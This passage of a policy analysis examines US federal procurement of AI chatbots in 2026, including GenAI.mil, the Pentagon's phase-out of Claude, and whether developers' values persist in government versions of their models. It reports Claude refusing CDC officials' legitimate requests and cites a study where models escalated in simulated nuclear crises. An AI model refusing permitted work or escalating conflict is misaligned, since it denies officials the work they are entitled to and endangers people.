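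Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, argues that agencies lose much of their bargaining power by the time the discounts end, because staff have built habits around one product and stored their projects in it. She told FedScoop that this might not be traditional technical lock-in, but that behavioural lock-in had already arrived. Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, compared the discounts with the "free" security upgrade that Microsoft offered government customers after the cyberattacks of the early 2020s, and warned that such offers are not really free.

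GSA defends the deals by saying that agencies wanted to try new technology before committing to a lengthy purchase. That is reasonable, and a cheap trial of several products could reduce lock-in by letting staff compare them. But shortly before the original deadline of 30 September 2026, FedScoop found no clear public plan for what would follow. Google's reseller said only that customers would have to renew at a price per user, and Anthropic's gave no renewal terms. An agency could not have known at the start what it would pay once its staff relied on the product.

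When the deals ran out, prices rose, though not for every product. On 1 October, OpenAI began charging by the token, a small piece of text used to measure usage. Anthropic extended its $1 offer by a month and then did the same. Google kept its price and extended its offer twice, most recently until 28 February 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). Neither OpenAI's new deal nor Anthropic's requires a minimum purchase, so an agency can leave without paying a penalty. But *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) pointed out that charging by use makes bills hard to predict, because a few heavy users can account for much of the cost.

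HHS is the best example so far of an introductory deal turning into dependence. Twelve days before the $1 offer was due to end, the department published a notice that it planned to give Anthropic a contract without competition, to keep Claude available while it prepared a wider contest. It argued that only Claude could meet its needs, but the needs it listed were chat, drafting, summaries, data analysis, application access and administrative controls, which most leading chatbots provide. Tillipman told Alder (2026), in *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*, that the notice looked like an admission of dependence and that the inconvenience of switching does not normally justify skipping competition.

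Yet HHS had managed without Claude earlier in the same year. Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool* reports that the department blocked staff from Claude in March, after the president's order against Anthropic, and told them to move their work to its other approved AI tools. GSA restored Anthropic's products to its purchasing schedule in April, after Judge Lin suspended the ban. The episode suggests that HHS could switch but preferred not to, and that a department can depend on a product enough to avoid a competition but still give it up when the president tells it to.

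### The head start on GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini as its only model. Officials said at the time that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. ChatGPT and Grok arrived on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*), so Gemini was the only model on the site for almost nine months. A dispute over contract terms kept Claude out. All three models on the site are approved at IL5.

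GenAI.mil gained most of its current users while Gemini was the only model available there. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department had just 80,000 AI users in December 2025 (DefenseScoop, 2026). The site had 1.3 million users by late May, 1.5 million by mid-June and 1.7 million when rival models arrived, out of a workforce of about 3 million (Fortune, 2026). More than half of the Pentagon's staff had therefore tried the site before it offered an alternative to Gemini.

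Fewer people probably depend on Gemini than the number of users suggests. CDO Magazine (2026) reported 57 million prompts from the first 1.3 million users, or about 44 each in five and a half months. Someone who relied on a chatbot for daily work could send that many in a week, so many of these people had probably tried Gemini a few times and stopped. Others had put more work into it. Users had uploaded 6.9 million documents by May, and by April they had built more than 100,000 agents (versions of the assistant set up for a particular task), according to Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). An office that has built an agent to draft its travel orders has more reason to stay with Gemini than a casual user does.

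Accreditation explains at least part of the delay for ChatGPT. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the Pentagon added it only after months of security testing. OpenAI had expected to start in early July, according to *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026), and missed that date by nearly two months. Google had an advantage because it is its own host. A 2025 copy of the Pentagon's list of cloud products on the DoD Cyber Exchange already included Google services at IL4, so Google could build on an environment the Pentagon knew, while OpenAI had to bring a new service through review. The Pentagon may also have needed time to negotiate with OpenAI and xAI, but public records don't show how much time went to negotiation and how much to testing.

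A vendor's head start should be easier to overcome on a shared website than in a separate product, because users can try a rival without a new login or purchase. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* suggested getting a second and third opinion from the new models. If Gemini's share of use fell quickly after August, that would be good evidence that a nine-month head start alone does not produce much lock-in. If its share stayed high, habit could be the reason, but staff might also prefer Gemini on its merits.

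### Measuring concentration

Public records show which products are approved, but not how much agencies use each one. FedRAMP's marketplace lists authorizations and has at times listed reuses. Its entry for *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform*, a product certified in February 2026, showed one authorization and no reuses. Each authorization could represent an office of ten people or a department of 50,000. The Pentagon's list of approved cloud products gives each product's impact level and status, but not its number of users.

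FedRAMP approvals could be concentrated among a few model developers even though they do not look especially concentrated among vendors. In November 2026, FedRAMP's website listed products from many little-known companies, such as KineticCode, NorthWatch and Veoci, alongside familiar names such as GitHub. But many AI products pass their users' requests to a model that another company developed, so twenty approved products could bring in the values of only two or three developers. Measuring this concentration would require knowing which model each product uses, and vendors can change the model.

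Agencies also publish yearly inventories of how they use AI. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) used them, with other public reports, to identify which agencies the president's order would affect. The federal personnel office, for example, had listed Claude as a pilot. These inventories can show that an agency uses a model, and sometimes what for, but they don't show each model's share of use, because a small trial and a department-wide tool can each appear as one entry.

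Introductory prices make contract data even less reliable for this purpose. In February 2026 a State Department bureau placed an $18,960 order with Anthropic, according to Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump's directive* (2026). The price was about 40,000 times that of a deal that gave a whole department Gemini for 47 cents. The Pentagon's large AI contracts do not help either, because Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each received one worth up to $200 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's GSA seals major Google contract*, and these identical ceilings do not show what the Pentagon actually spent. When an agency buys a model through a host or a reseller, the contract may not name the developer.

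Anthropic reported that about 500 federal, state and local organisations used Claude in October 2026 and that use in federal civilian agencies had grown about 20-fold in a year, but it did not give the starting figure. OpenAI's million users include state and local staff, and some of them may also use Claude. The developers' own figures make it fairly clear that a handful of developers supply the general-purpose chatbots available to most federal employees, but they don't show how use divides among those developers. GenAI.mil before 31 August 2026 is an exception, because all its users were using Gemini.

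## What does it cost to replace a model already in use?

A vendor that enters government early keeps its users only if they still prefer its product or find it hard to leave. The best evidence of how hard leaving is comes from 2026, when the Pentagon ordered Claude off its systems after Anthropic refused a term allowing any lawful use. People familiar with the work predicted that replacing Claude would take between minutes and 18 months. About six months after the written order, the Pentagon's technology chief said the move was about 90% complete. Accreditation accounts for part of that time, but the Pentagon also had to rebuild software, test the new models and retrain staff, as a private company would.

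### Low prices first, higher prices later

Klemperer (1995), in *Competition When Consumers Have Switching Costs*, traced the costs of switching suppliers to several sources, including equipment that works with only one supplier's products, the effort of learning to use a new brand, and doubt about the quality of untried brands. All of these can affect an agency that has connected its files to one model and trained its staff to use it.

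Suppose two equally good chatbots each cost $100 per user per year to provide, and moving from one to the other would cost an agency $40 per user. The supplier the agency chooses can charge up to $140 in the second year, because switching to a rival that charges $100 would also cost the agency $140, including the move. Both suppliers expect this extra $40, so they compete for it in the first year, and the opening price could fall as low as $60.

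The agency in this example pays $200 over two years, the same as it would if switching were free. A cheap introductory offer can therefore compensate a customer in advance for a higher price later. In *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007), a survey of this research, Farrell and Klemperer accepted that competition for new customers can work this well, but concluded that switching costs more often weaken competition and help established firms. Switching costs also make customers slower to respond to change. If the rival improved its chatbot enough to be worth $30 more per user, the agency would not switch, because moving would cost $40. It would also keep a model whose values it had come to dislike, unless it disliked them enough to pay for the move.

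The $1 deals of 2025, two of which were replaced by usage charges in October 2026, appear to fit this pattern. But the price rise is weak evidence of lock-in, because no developer could have kept serving whole departments for $1. Charging dependent agencies more than new ones would be stronger evidence, but vendors can't easily do that when GSA negotiates one price for the whole government.

Switching costs appear to have influenced federal computer purchases before. Greenstein (1993), in *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages in Federal Computer Procurement?*, found that agencies buying mainframes tended to return to a vendor they already used, even after he allowed for other reasons that vendor might suit them. A program written for one maker's mainframe often would not run on another's. Language models should be easier to replace, because they all accept instructions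 in ordinary English.

### What the Pentagon had to redo

The military used Claude mainly to find patterns in large numbers of intelligence reports and summarise the findings, according to a source quoted in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) reported that staff also used it to write software and automate internal work, often from inside other systems. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, described Claude as closer to a chatbot on top of existing software than to an agent working on its own.

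Accreditation can add almost nothing to the cost of replacing a model if the agency's host already offers an approved rival. In February 2026 the Pentagon had no such rival for secret work, so it first had to approve a substitute. Its classified networks carried only two large generative models, of which only Claude was a frontier model, according to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools*. A defence official said one key reason was that Claude was the easiest to install on Amazon's cloud, which supplies the largest part of the Pentagon's shared cloud programme. Google ran Gemini on its own cloud, xAI worked with Oracle, and OpenAI worked mainly with Microsoft.

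Engineers then had to rebuild prompts and software connections. A program that sends Claude an intelligence report and files the answer has to be connected to the new model, and a prompt refined on Claude may work less well with another model. A bank changing its chatbot would have to do the same work, but on a classified network the reworked system may also need new security accreditation, which makes the rebuilding more expensive.

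The military also had to test the replacement on real tasks. Defense One's sources expected operators to check that new models worked as the military needed, and to re-examine how they shared data in real time with intelligence agencies, which also used Claude widely. Any careful customer would run such tests, but at the Pentagon they overlap with accreditation, because the Pentagon evaluates each new model before approving it for operations.

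The cost of retraining staff has almost nothing to do with accreditation. People who had used Claude for months knew which prompts worked badly and which answers needed checking. Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the replacement made different ones. She studies automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, and expected a slightly higher risk of it early in the transition. The risk was highest for staff who had most customised the way they worked with Claude.

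The Pentagon could also lose useful capabilities while it waited for a replacement. Parameter, a news site, reported that some staff had gone back to programs such as Microsoft Excel for complex data queries that Claude used to handle. Software developers were frustrated at losing Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The severity of the disruption depends on the quality of the alternatives, and accreditation affects how long it lasts.

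An agency pays some of the costs of replacing a model even if it never changes supplier. When Anthropic releases a new Claude, the Pentagon has to test it and staff have to learn how it behaves. The switching cost is only the extra cost of moving to another company's model, so it is smaller than the total cost of installing and learning the replacement.

### Forecasts from minutes to 18 months

The forecasts that circulated in February and March 2026 covered different parts of this work. The table includes one from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), and one from Joe Saunders, head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, whom Parameter quoted.

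| Forecast | What it covered | Who made it | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Installing a different model | Scientific American, drawing on a source close to Palantir | Palantir benefits if customers think its software can work with any model |
| More than a month | Starting to move off the Claude tools used in Iran operations | Stanley | He was responsible for finding alternatives |
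| Three months or more | Regaining an equally powerful tool on classified networks | Unnamed people familiar with the dispute, in Defense One | Unknown, though they described Anthropic as accommodating |
| Six months | Removing Claude from the Pentagon | Hegseth | He wanted to show that the Pentagon did not need Anthropic |
| 12 months or more | Replacing the capability | The same unnamed people | As above |
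| 12 to 18 months | Recertifying other systems for classified networks | Saunders | Contractors would have to do much of the work |
| Up to 18 months | Replacing Claude in existing work | Pentagon users, in Capacity | Many of them preferred Claude |

The shortest and longest forecasts can both be right, because installing a model is a small part of replacing it. The source close to Palantir said only that the swap was simple, and Kahn warned in the same article that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. The two 18-month forecasts should probably count as one piece of evidence, because the Parameter and Capacity articles overlap so much that they may be based on the same interviews.

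Saunders and the Pentagon users gave similar figures for the delay but explained it differently. Saunders attributed it to recertification, which would make accreditation the main obstacle. The users put more blame on the work of retraining tools, rebuilding connections and checking systems that already depended on Claude than on procurement. If the users were right, an agency would have been slow to replace Claude even if every rival had already been approved.

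### The removal, March to September 2026

President Trump announced a six-month phase-out of Anthropic's products on 27 February. Hegseth gave the Pentagon the same period, so its first deadline was 27 August. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered commanders to remove the products within 180 days, by 2 September. She sent an almost identical memo on 2 April, which restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

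The extension probably had a legal cause. Lin (2026) suspended the government's measures against Anthropic on 26 March but delayed the effect of her order by seven days, until 2 April. The order still allowed the Pentagon to change suppliers lawfully. Davies's second memo, dated 2 April, no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply chain risk. The Pentagon seems to have reset the deadline to make the removal legally safer, so the extra month is weak evidence of how hard the technical work was.

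Paperwork took up some of the remaining time. The Air Force issued its own order on 21 May, seven weeks after Davies's second memo, although the order was less than a page long. The Air Force Research Laboratory wrote to its contractors on 9 July asking them to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove the products by 1 September. Breaking Defense pointed out that a contractor might not know where it used Claude, because software companies often build on each other's products.

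Others delayed on purpose. Parameter reported that one federal agency's chief information officer planned to move slowly, hoping for a settlement, and that some contractors were using the time before the deadline to set up workflows with Claude. Some offices were therefore not trying to leave for part of that time, and a customer in a hurry might have finished sooner.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in June that the transition was about two-thirds complete, according to MeriTalk. BFM.ru's *Пентагон попрощается с Anthropic к концу сентября*, a Russian news item, put it at 90% on 26 August, the day before Hegseth's original deadline. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 10 September Michael said about 90% of the work on classified systems was complete and that he expected to finish by the end of the month.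 The figure may have stayed at about 90% over those two weeks because of rounding, or because the hardest systems came last.

These percentages are rough. It is unclear whether Michael was counting systems, users or tasks. He had also led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had a reason to present the move as a success. Davies could exempt critical national security work with no workable alternative. If she did, and Michael left those systems out, his figure would omit some of the most difficult cases.

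Michael's forecast for the last tenth of the move does not prove that the Pentagon finished on time. The courts gave it no reason to stop. Lin's final ruling on 27 August did not require the Pentagon to keep Claude, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion on 25 September. Even if the remaining work had run three months past the final deadline, the whole move would have taken less than ten months from Davies's first memo, which is longer than Hegseth ordered but shorter than the forecasts of a year or more.

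The speed of Palantir's move is more surprising. Palantir had used Claude Code to build its Maven Smart System, which helps the military analyse intelligence and choose targets. Parameter reported that the company would have to rebuild parts of the software with another model. Yet Michael said in September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", so one of the most deeply integrated uses of Claude was among the earlier ones to change.

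Palantir had contracts worth more than $1 billion to protect, and it could replace the model for all of Maven's users by itself. An office that had built its own tools around Claude would have had to find staff to rebuild them. The Pentagon kept Palantir's software and changed the model inside it, which is good evidence that a customer can depend more on the company that hosts a model than on the company that developed it.

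### How much of the delay came from accreditation

GenAI.mil gives some idea of how long approval can take when there is little to rebuild, since its users needed only another option on a website they already used. In February a Pentagon official told Defense One that he expected more frontier models to be widely available there before summer, but Vincent reported that ChatGPT and Grok did not arrive until 31 August. Contract talks, rather than security testing, may account for some of that wait.

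On classified networks, approval seems to have been a smaller part of the delay. The Pentagon announced agreements with its new suppliers on 1 May, and by June Michael was reporting that OpenAI's models and Gemini were going onto those networks with little disruption. If two-thirds of the work had moved by then, at least one substitute must have been ready for much of it. The last third took at least three more months. Some networks may have needed separate approvals, but rebuilding, testing and slow administration probably explain most of that time, as the Pentagon users had predicted.

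Unusual circumstances helped the Pentagon move this fast. The president and the defence secretary had ordered the change, and OpenAI announced a deal for classified work within hours of the ban. Officials also shortened the approval process for new suppliers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help remove Claude if the Pentagon wanted another vendor, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Because Anthropic could not switch off a model that a customer was already running, the military could keep using Claude while it prepared replacements.

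An agency that wanted to switch suppliers because a rival was somewhat cheaper, or because it disliked the slant of a model's summaries, would have much less help than the Pentagon had. Its approvals might take longer, and its managers would have to explain to their own staff why the disruption was worthwhile. The Pentagon's experience is therefore a better guide to what a powerful customer can do in an emergency than to how often ordinary agencies will switch.

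### Mixed views of the replacements

Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models, and found Grok much faster than either. He was relaying other people's opinions, and he was the official responsible for the change. The users may also have been comparing new models with an old version of Claude, because the Pentagon had little reason to install new versions while it was removing Claude.

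People who had opposed the ban were less impressed. In March an IT contractor told Parameter's source that Claude gave the best results and that Grok often gave conflicting answers to the same question. An intelligence analyst might accept a slower model to get consistent answers, while someone sorting thousands of routine messages might prefer Grok's speed. Michael himself said that each model suited different missions.

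One official told Vincent in September that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer. The official complained that GenAI.mil offered no way to connect other programs to its models and could not work inside an email inbox. A Pentagon version of Claude with the same restrictions would have lost much of its advantage, so the time saved does not measure how much better Claude is than the models on GenAI.mil. Another official was happy enough with GenAI.mil to refuse to look at any work from the team that staff had not first run through AI.

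Michael also argued that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because any supplier might fall behind. The Pentagon now has several suppliers on its classified networks. If it keeps their approvals current and tests its software with more than one model, the next replacement should cost less than this one. Keeping several models ready also costs money, since the Pentagon must evaluate every new version of each model.

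### Agencies that stopped within days

Trump's six-month phase-out also covered civilian agencies, as Defense One (2026) reported, but the federal personnel office and HHS blocked Claude before the six months were up. MeriTalk listed eight agencies that issued final orders to stop using Anthropic's products, including the Treasury, State and Energy Departments.

Many civilian staff used Claude as a separate chat assistant, which an agency can block without changing its other software. The personnel office was only piloting it, and HHS had other approved chatbots. Neither agency had to install a new model on a secret network during a war.

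It is also much easier to stop using a model than to replace it. About a week after the ban, an investor in defence start-ups said that ten of his firm's companies had backed away from using Claude for defence work but were still replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. The Pentagon could probably have cut off most of its users just as quickly. It kept Claude running because it was using the model in the war with Iran and did not yet have a substitute.

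## Do a developer's values survive in the government version of a model?

When the Pentagon replaced Claude with ChatGPT and Gemini on its classified networks, its analysts may have started using models with different values. That depends on whether the companies' models differ in their values and whether those differences survive in the versions the companies supply to governments. Researchers have measured clear differences between commercial models. They know much less about government versions, because few outsiders can test them and developers publish little about how these versions are trained.

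### How commercial models differ

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tested how firmly six models held to a value by giving them requests that raised an ethical concern and telling them to ignore it. An agency's equivalent might be a request to plan office closures without considering disabled visitors. Anthropic's Opus rejected the restricted task and offered an alternative that respected the concern on 91% of the items, and OpenAI's GPT-5 did so on 89%. The rate was 61% for Qwen and 41% for DeepSeek, both from Chinese companies, and 23% for Google's Gemini and 12% for Meta's Llama. Of the 15 pairs of models, 13 differed by more than chance is likely to explain.

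ChatGPT and Gemini are both on GenAI.mil, so the gap between them could matter to Pentagon staff. If the military versions behaved like the commercial ones, an officer who asked both for the same one-sided plan would usually get a counter-proposal from ChatGPT but usually not from Gemini. The models in the test may already be out of date, because by August 2026, when the paper appeared, the certified ChatGPT Enterprise offered agencies GPT-5.6.

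The ranking also depends on what counts as a refusal. By another of the paper's measures, DeepSeek did not resist the instruction on any of 100 items, although without the instruction it was among the models that most often put the ethical concern first. DeepSeek was the only one of the six that showed its reasoning. In 83 cases its reasoning mentioned the concern but set it aside as a condition of the task, and in the other 17 it did not mention the concern. An official who saw only the finished answer could not tell these cases apart. The other five models judged the answers, so the scores may include their mistakes about what counts as an objection.

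Grok, the third model on GenAI.mil, seems to refuse less than its rivals. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) measured how often models refused to be steered towards or away from particular values. Claude-4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss had comparatively high refusal rates, and Grok-4 had one of the lowest. The models differed most over universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and benevolence (care for the people close to one). Claude-4 often refused when asked to oppose these values. Microsoft's Phi-4 seldom refused, but its answers hardly moved in the requested direction, so its low refusal rate overstates how far it complied.

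Models also differ when researchers don't tell them which value to favour. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) compared 12 models on scenarios in which two values conflict. For many of the 26 kinds of value it tracked, models from the same company resembled one another and differed from other companies' models. Some models expressed certain values 4.5 times as often as others. A few gave politically biased answers, and some refused morally debatable questions that the rest treated as harmless. These results come from the scenarios where the models disagreed most, so the 4.5 figure applies to hard cases and not to everyday questions.

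*Are We Aligned?* (2025) found much more agreement with a simpler test, which asked models directly which of two values should come first in a given situation. They consistently put safety above human autonomy and transparency, and nearly all put fairness and privacy above performance. Their rankings closely matched those of AI practitioners and a representative sample of Americans. The models were older, but that probably doesn't fully explain the agreement. Two models that both rank fairness above performance when asked can still differ over whether to raise fairness when an official asks only for a faster way to process claims. For government work, that difference matters more than a difference in stated rankings.

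Models from rival developers may also share an unwanted tendency. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises. The usual human reluctance to use nuclear weapons did not stop the models from escalating, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under severe pressure. At most, they reduced the violence. The models might be more cautious when advising a real leader than when playing one in a game. But if the tendency carries over, a ministry could not avoid it by switching between these three suppliers.

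All such measurements are sensitive to wording. In *VALUEFLOW*, one way of phrasing the researchers' request drew fewer refusals from most models, but not from gpt-oss or Phi-4. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used a psychological model of how polite speakers weigh competing goals, such as being informative and being kind. The balance shifted predictably when the researchers told language models to put certain goals first, and letting the models reason briefly before answering strengthened their existing tendencies.

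This sensitivity matters in practice because a host or agency usually adds standing instructions to a model, which the user may never see, and these could move its answers somewhat away from what the developer intended. The six-model test suggests that the effect would vary by developer. Opus and GPT-5 would often resist an instruction to ignore an ethical concern, while Llama seldom would, so the agency's preferences would affect the answers more if it had bought Llama.

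### What changes in a government version

A developer can put its ordinary model in a protected environment, change the safeguards around it, or train a different model. The certified ChatGPT Enterprise appears to be an ordinary model in a protected environment, so it should keep the values OpenAI trained into it. Many civilian staff who use a chatbot for drafting and summaries are probably using an ordinary model too.

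Anthropic built separate models, called Claude Gov, for national security customers. It says that it designed them around feedback from government users, that they "refuse less when engaging with classified information", and that they went through the same safety testing as its other models. Fewer refusals don't necessarily mean different values. A commercial model might decline to summarise a document marked secret because the document looks like a leak, whereas an analyst on a classified network is allowed to read it. But the safety testing doesn't show that Claude Gov makes the same judgements as the public version in other respects. Two models could pass the same test for dangerous behaviour and still leave different facts out of a summary.

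*Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, but it may not apply to Claude Gov. It covers "our mainline, general-access Claude models" and acknowledges that some models for specialised uses "don't fully fit". According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, an Anthropic spokesperson told a journalist who asked about the military that models deployed there "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". The article calls this a serious defect because it leaves out the setting where ethics matter most. The spokesperson added that Anthropic did not at that time offer alternative constitutions to specialised customers. Claude Gov may therefore have been trained on the whole document, part of it or something else, and the public cannot tell which.

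This uncertainty affects one of the court rulings. Judge Katsas took his account of Claude's training partly from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said the training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality", as the D.C. Circuit quoted him. That fairly describes the Claude the public uses. But the Pentagon's classified networks used Claude Gov, and how much of the description fits that model depends on training that Anthropic has not disclosed.

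Two days after the president's ban, *We're Talking About Terms of Use, But the Issue is Embedded Judgment* (2026) called the quarrel over permitted uses a red herring. It proposed that military buyers ask what constitution, or similar document, a developer had trained into any model it offered. "Red herring" goes too far, since Anthropic lost its place over two specific contract terms. But the question is a good one, because a contract does not show how a model will behave.

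OpenAI has made the firmest public commitment to keeping its safety training in a classified version. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it promised not to supply "'guardrails off' or non-safety trained models". It also said it would run and update its own classifiers (programs that check requests and answers for prohibited uses) and keep security-cleared OpenAI staff involved. If OpenAI keeps to this, more of the company's influence will reach military users than Anthropic's did through Claude Gov, whose monitor could record a risk score but not block anything.

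OpenAI published the statement to defend a deal it had made within hours of its rival's exclusion, and in it accused other developers of removing safeguards and relying mainly on usage policies. The court's findings about Claude Gov partly support that accusation. But a promise to use a safety-trained model does not specify what the training contains. The statement does not mention the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave.

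The version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil is harder to judge. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) describes safeguards in the model and the platform "supporting all lawful uses". That could mean the model will refuse nothing lawful, or only that the safeguards should not obstruct the paperwork the company had in mind. A Pentagon official told Tucker that the product was "engineered in a way to be separate from the commercial model". He was explaining how the Pentagon protects sensitive data, so he probably meant a separate computing environment, not separately trained values. A former official described the preparation as finding computing power, tracking users' security conditions, and having the National Security Agency look for ways that attackers might get in or the model might get out. All of this could be done without changing ChatGPT's judgements.

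Google reportedly gave the government more control. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), citing The Information, reported that Google had agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request when it made Gemini available for classified work. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had tried to prevent the deal, described the same commitment in a public post quoted by Fortune (2026). Turner called the settings "safety filters", a term that usually means software around a model. Loosening a filter would let more requests through to Gemini without changing how Gemini had learned to respond. Officials might then get fewer refusals but still see the same slant in Gemini's summaries.

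The public knows least about Grok for Government. According to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the Pentagon's launch announcement promised several levels of reasoning and suggested uses such as market research and supply-chain management. Those details would help an officer judge whether Grok was useful, but not what it was likely to refuse or favour.

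Most of the work on GenAI.mil is routine, and Pentagon and OpenAI officials told Tucker that they did not want to use the site's models for combat. Retraining a leading model for one customer is expensive, and the developers had little reason to change the models' values for such work, so most of the models' trained tendencies have probably survived there. The models on classified networks are more likely to differ from the public ones, because those customers have unusual needs and enough influence to get changes made. An agency could check by giving the same few hundred prompts to the government and commercial versions and comparing the answers. The prompts should include ordinary summaries as well as provocative requests, since Rickman found Gemma's bias against women in routine care notes.

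### When Claude refused officials

The two courts that ruled on Anthropic's exclusion also disagreed about what its refusals meant. Katsas wrote that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" to prevent tasks the company objects to, and that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. He treated this as evidence that Claude might fail the Pentagon when it was needed. At the May hearing, he had worried that "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao had called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

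Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, however, considered the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) poor evidence of how Claude Gov would behave. The CDC had been using the commercial version of Claude. She found nothing in the record to indicate that the CDC thought Anthropic had introduced the limits maliciously or even negligently, or that the CDC was unhappy with the fix.

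Both accounts can be true, since Claude did refuse requests from officials and a version meant for them might not have. The judges disagreed about what to infer from the refusals. Katsas thought that a developer that could train some refusals into a model could train in others that the Pentagon would discover too late. Lin saw a fault that the company had helped to fix once it knew about it. Her reading fits the CDC case better, but it is less reassuring about a future model, because the agency found the problem only after its staff had started using the product.

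It is unclear what the CDC staff had asked. Many of them study dangerous diseases, and Anthropic trains Claude not to help make biological weapons, so a legitimate question about a virus may have looked like a forbidden one. If so, a value that most officials would share was applied too broadly. It is also unclear whether Anthropic and its partners changed the model, the safeguards around it or the CDC's access. If they only switched off a safeguard, Claude's trained tendencies would have stayed the same.

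In an email to the Pentagon during contract talks that began in December 2025, Anthropic described the CDC problem as "now almost resolved", so the repair was not finished before that month. Anthropic told the court that it had acted promptly, but the CDC could not override the refusals itself and had to wait for Anthropic and its partners to act.

The government's lawyers returned to the CDC case repeatedly in their briefs to Lin, which suggests that they had few stronger examples. In their other main incident, no one reported that Claude refused anything. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in an overseas military operation, which Bot Mutiny identifies, from press reports in the court record, as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Amodei later assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. Lin noted that the record did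 not show whether the executive was concerned about Claude's ability, the law or something else. The episode is not evidence about the model's values, though it may have given the Pentagon a reason to distrust the company.

The government also conceded to Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model. This weakens the idea that a customer can escape unexpected refusals by changing suppliers, because the replacement will also have been shaped by its training and may refuse just as unexpectedly.

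Court records probably also understate how often a model's values affect official work, because slanted summaries, unlike refusals, usually don't lead to complaints.

### What stays after the model has gone

Work done with a model remains in use after the model is removed. Lin found that defence contractors supplied the government with products that contained Claude or were made with its help. Trade associations told her that their members faced a "compliance crisis" where work done with Anthropic's tools was already part of what they sold. A contractor can disconnect Claude from a program quickly, but may not know which parts of the program or its manual Claude wrote.

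Most of that material probably carries no values worth worrying about. Code that sorts dates will sort them the same way regardless of whose model wrote it. But if Claude drafted a guide for scoring grant applications and nobody looked closely at the criteria, Claude's priorities could affect decisions for years after the agency stopped using Claude. This is conjecture, since the public record describes the disruption to contractors but not the contents of what they had made.

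An agency's contractor may also decide when the agency moves to a model with different values. According to Lin, one of Anthropic's partners switched from Claude to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Unless the agency tested the new model itself, it would have accepted the tendencies another developer had trained into that model because its supplier had switched.

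Prompts usually outlast a model as well. In January 2026 the Navy told its commands to move to GenAI.mil by 30 April (Military Times, 2026). Gemini was the only model on the site until the end of August, so Navy and Marine Corps offices must have built their first prompts and assistants there for Gemini. ChatGPT's military version lets staff save instructions as a custom assistant, so an office could paste in the ones it had written for Gemini.

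An old prompt may produce different results with a new model. Suppose an analyst never asked Claude to mention the risk to civilians because Claude always did so anyway. With a less forthcoming model, the same prompt might produce a report without that warning, and the analyst might assume the risk was low. Conversely, a prompt written to overcome Claude's hesitation might lead a less hesitant model to go further than the prompt's author wanted. Nobody has published an account of either problem, but both follow from the differences researchers have measured between commercial models.

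Tests can preserve an old model's values more directly. Lin said evaluations of each new Claude model compared its answers with human responses and model baselines. If evaluators judged Claude's successor against Claude's past answers, they would give higher marks to a model that resembled Claude, including in its biases. The Pentagon may have avoided this by relying on human answers. If it did not, part of Anthropic's influence could remain in the test after every copy of Claude was removed.

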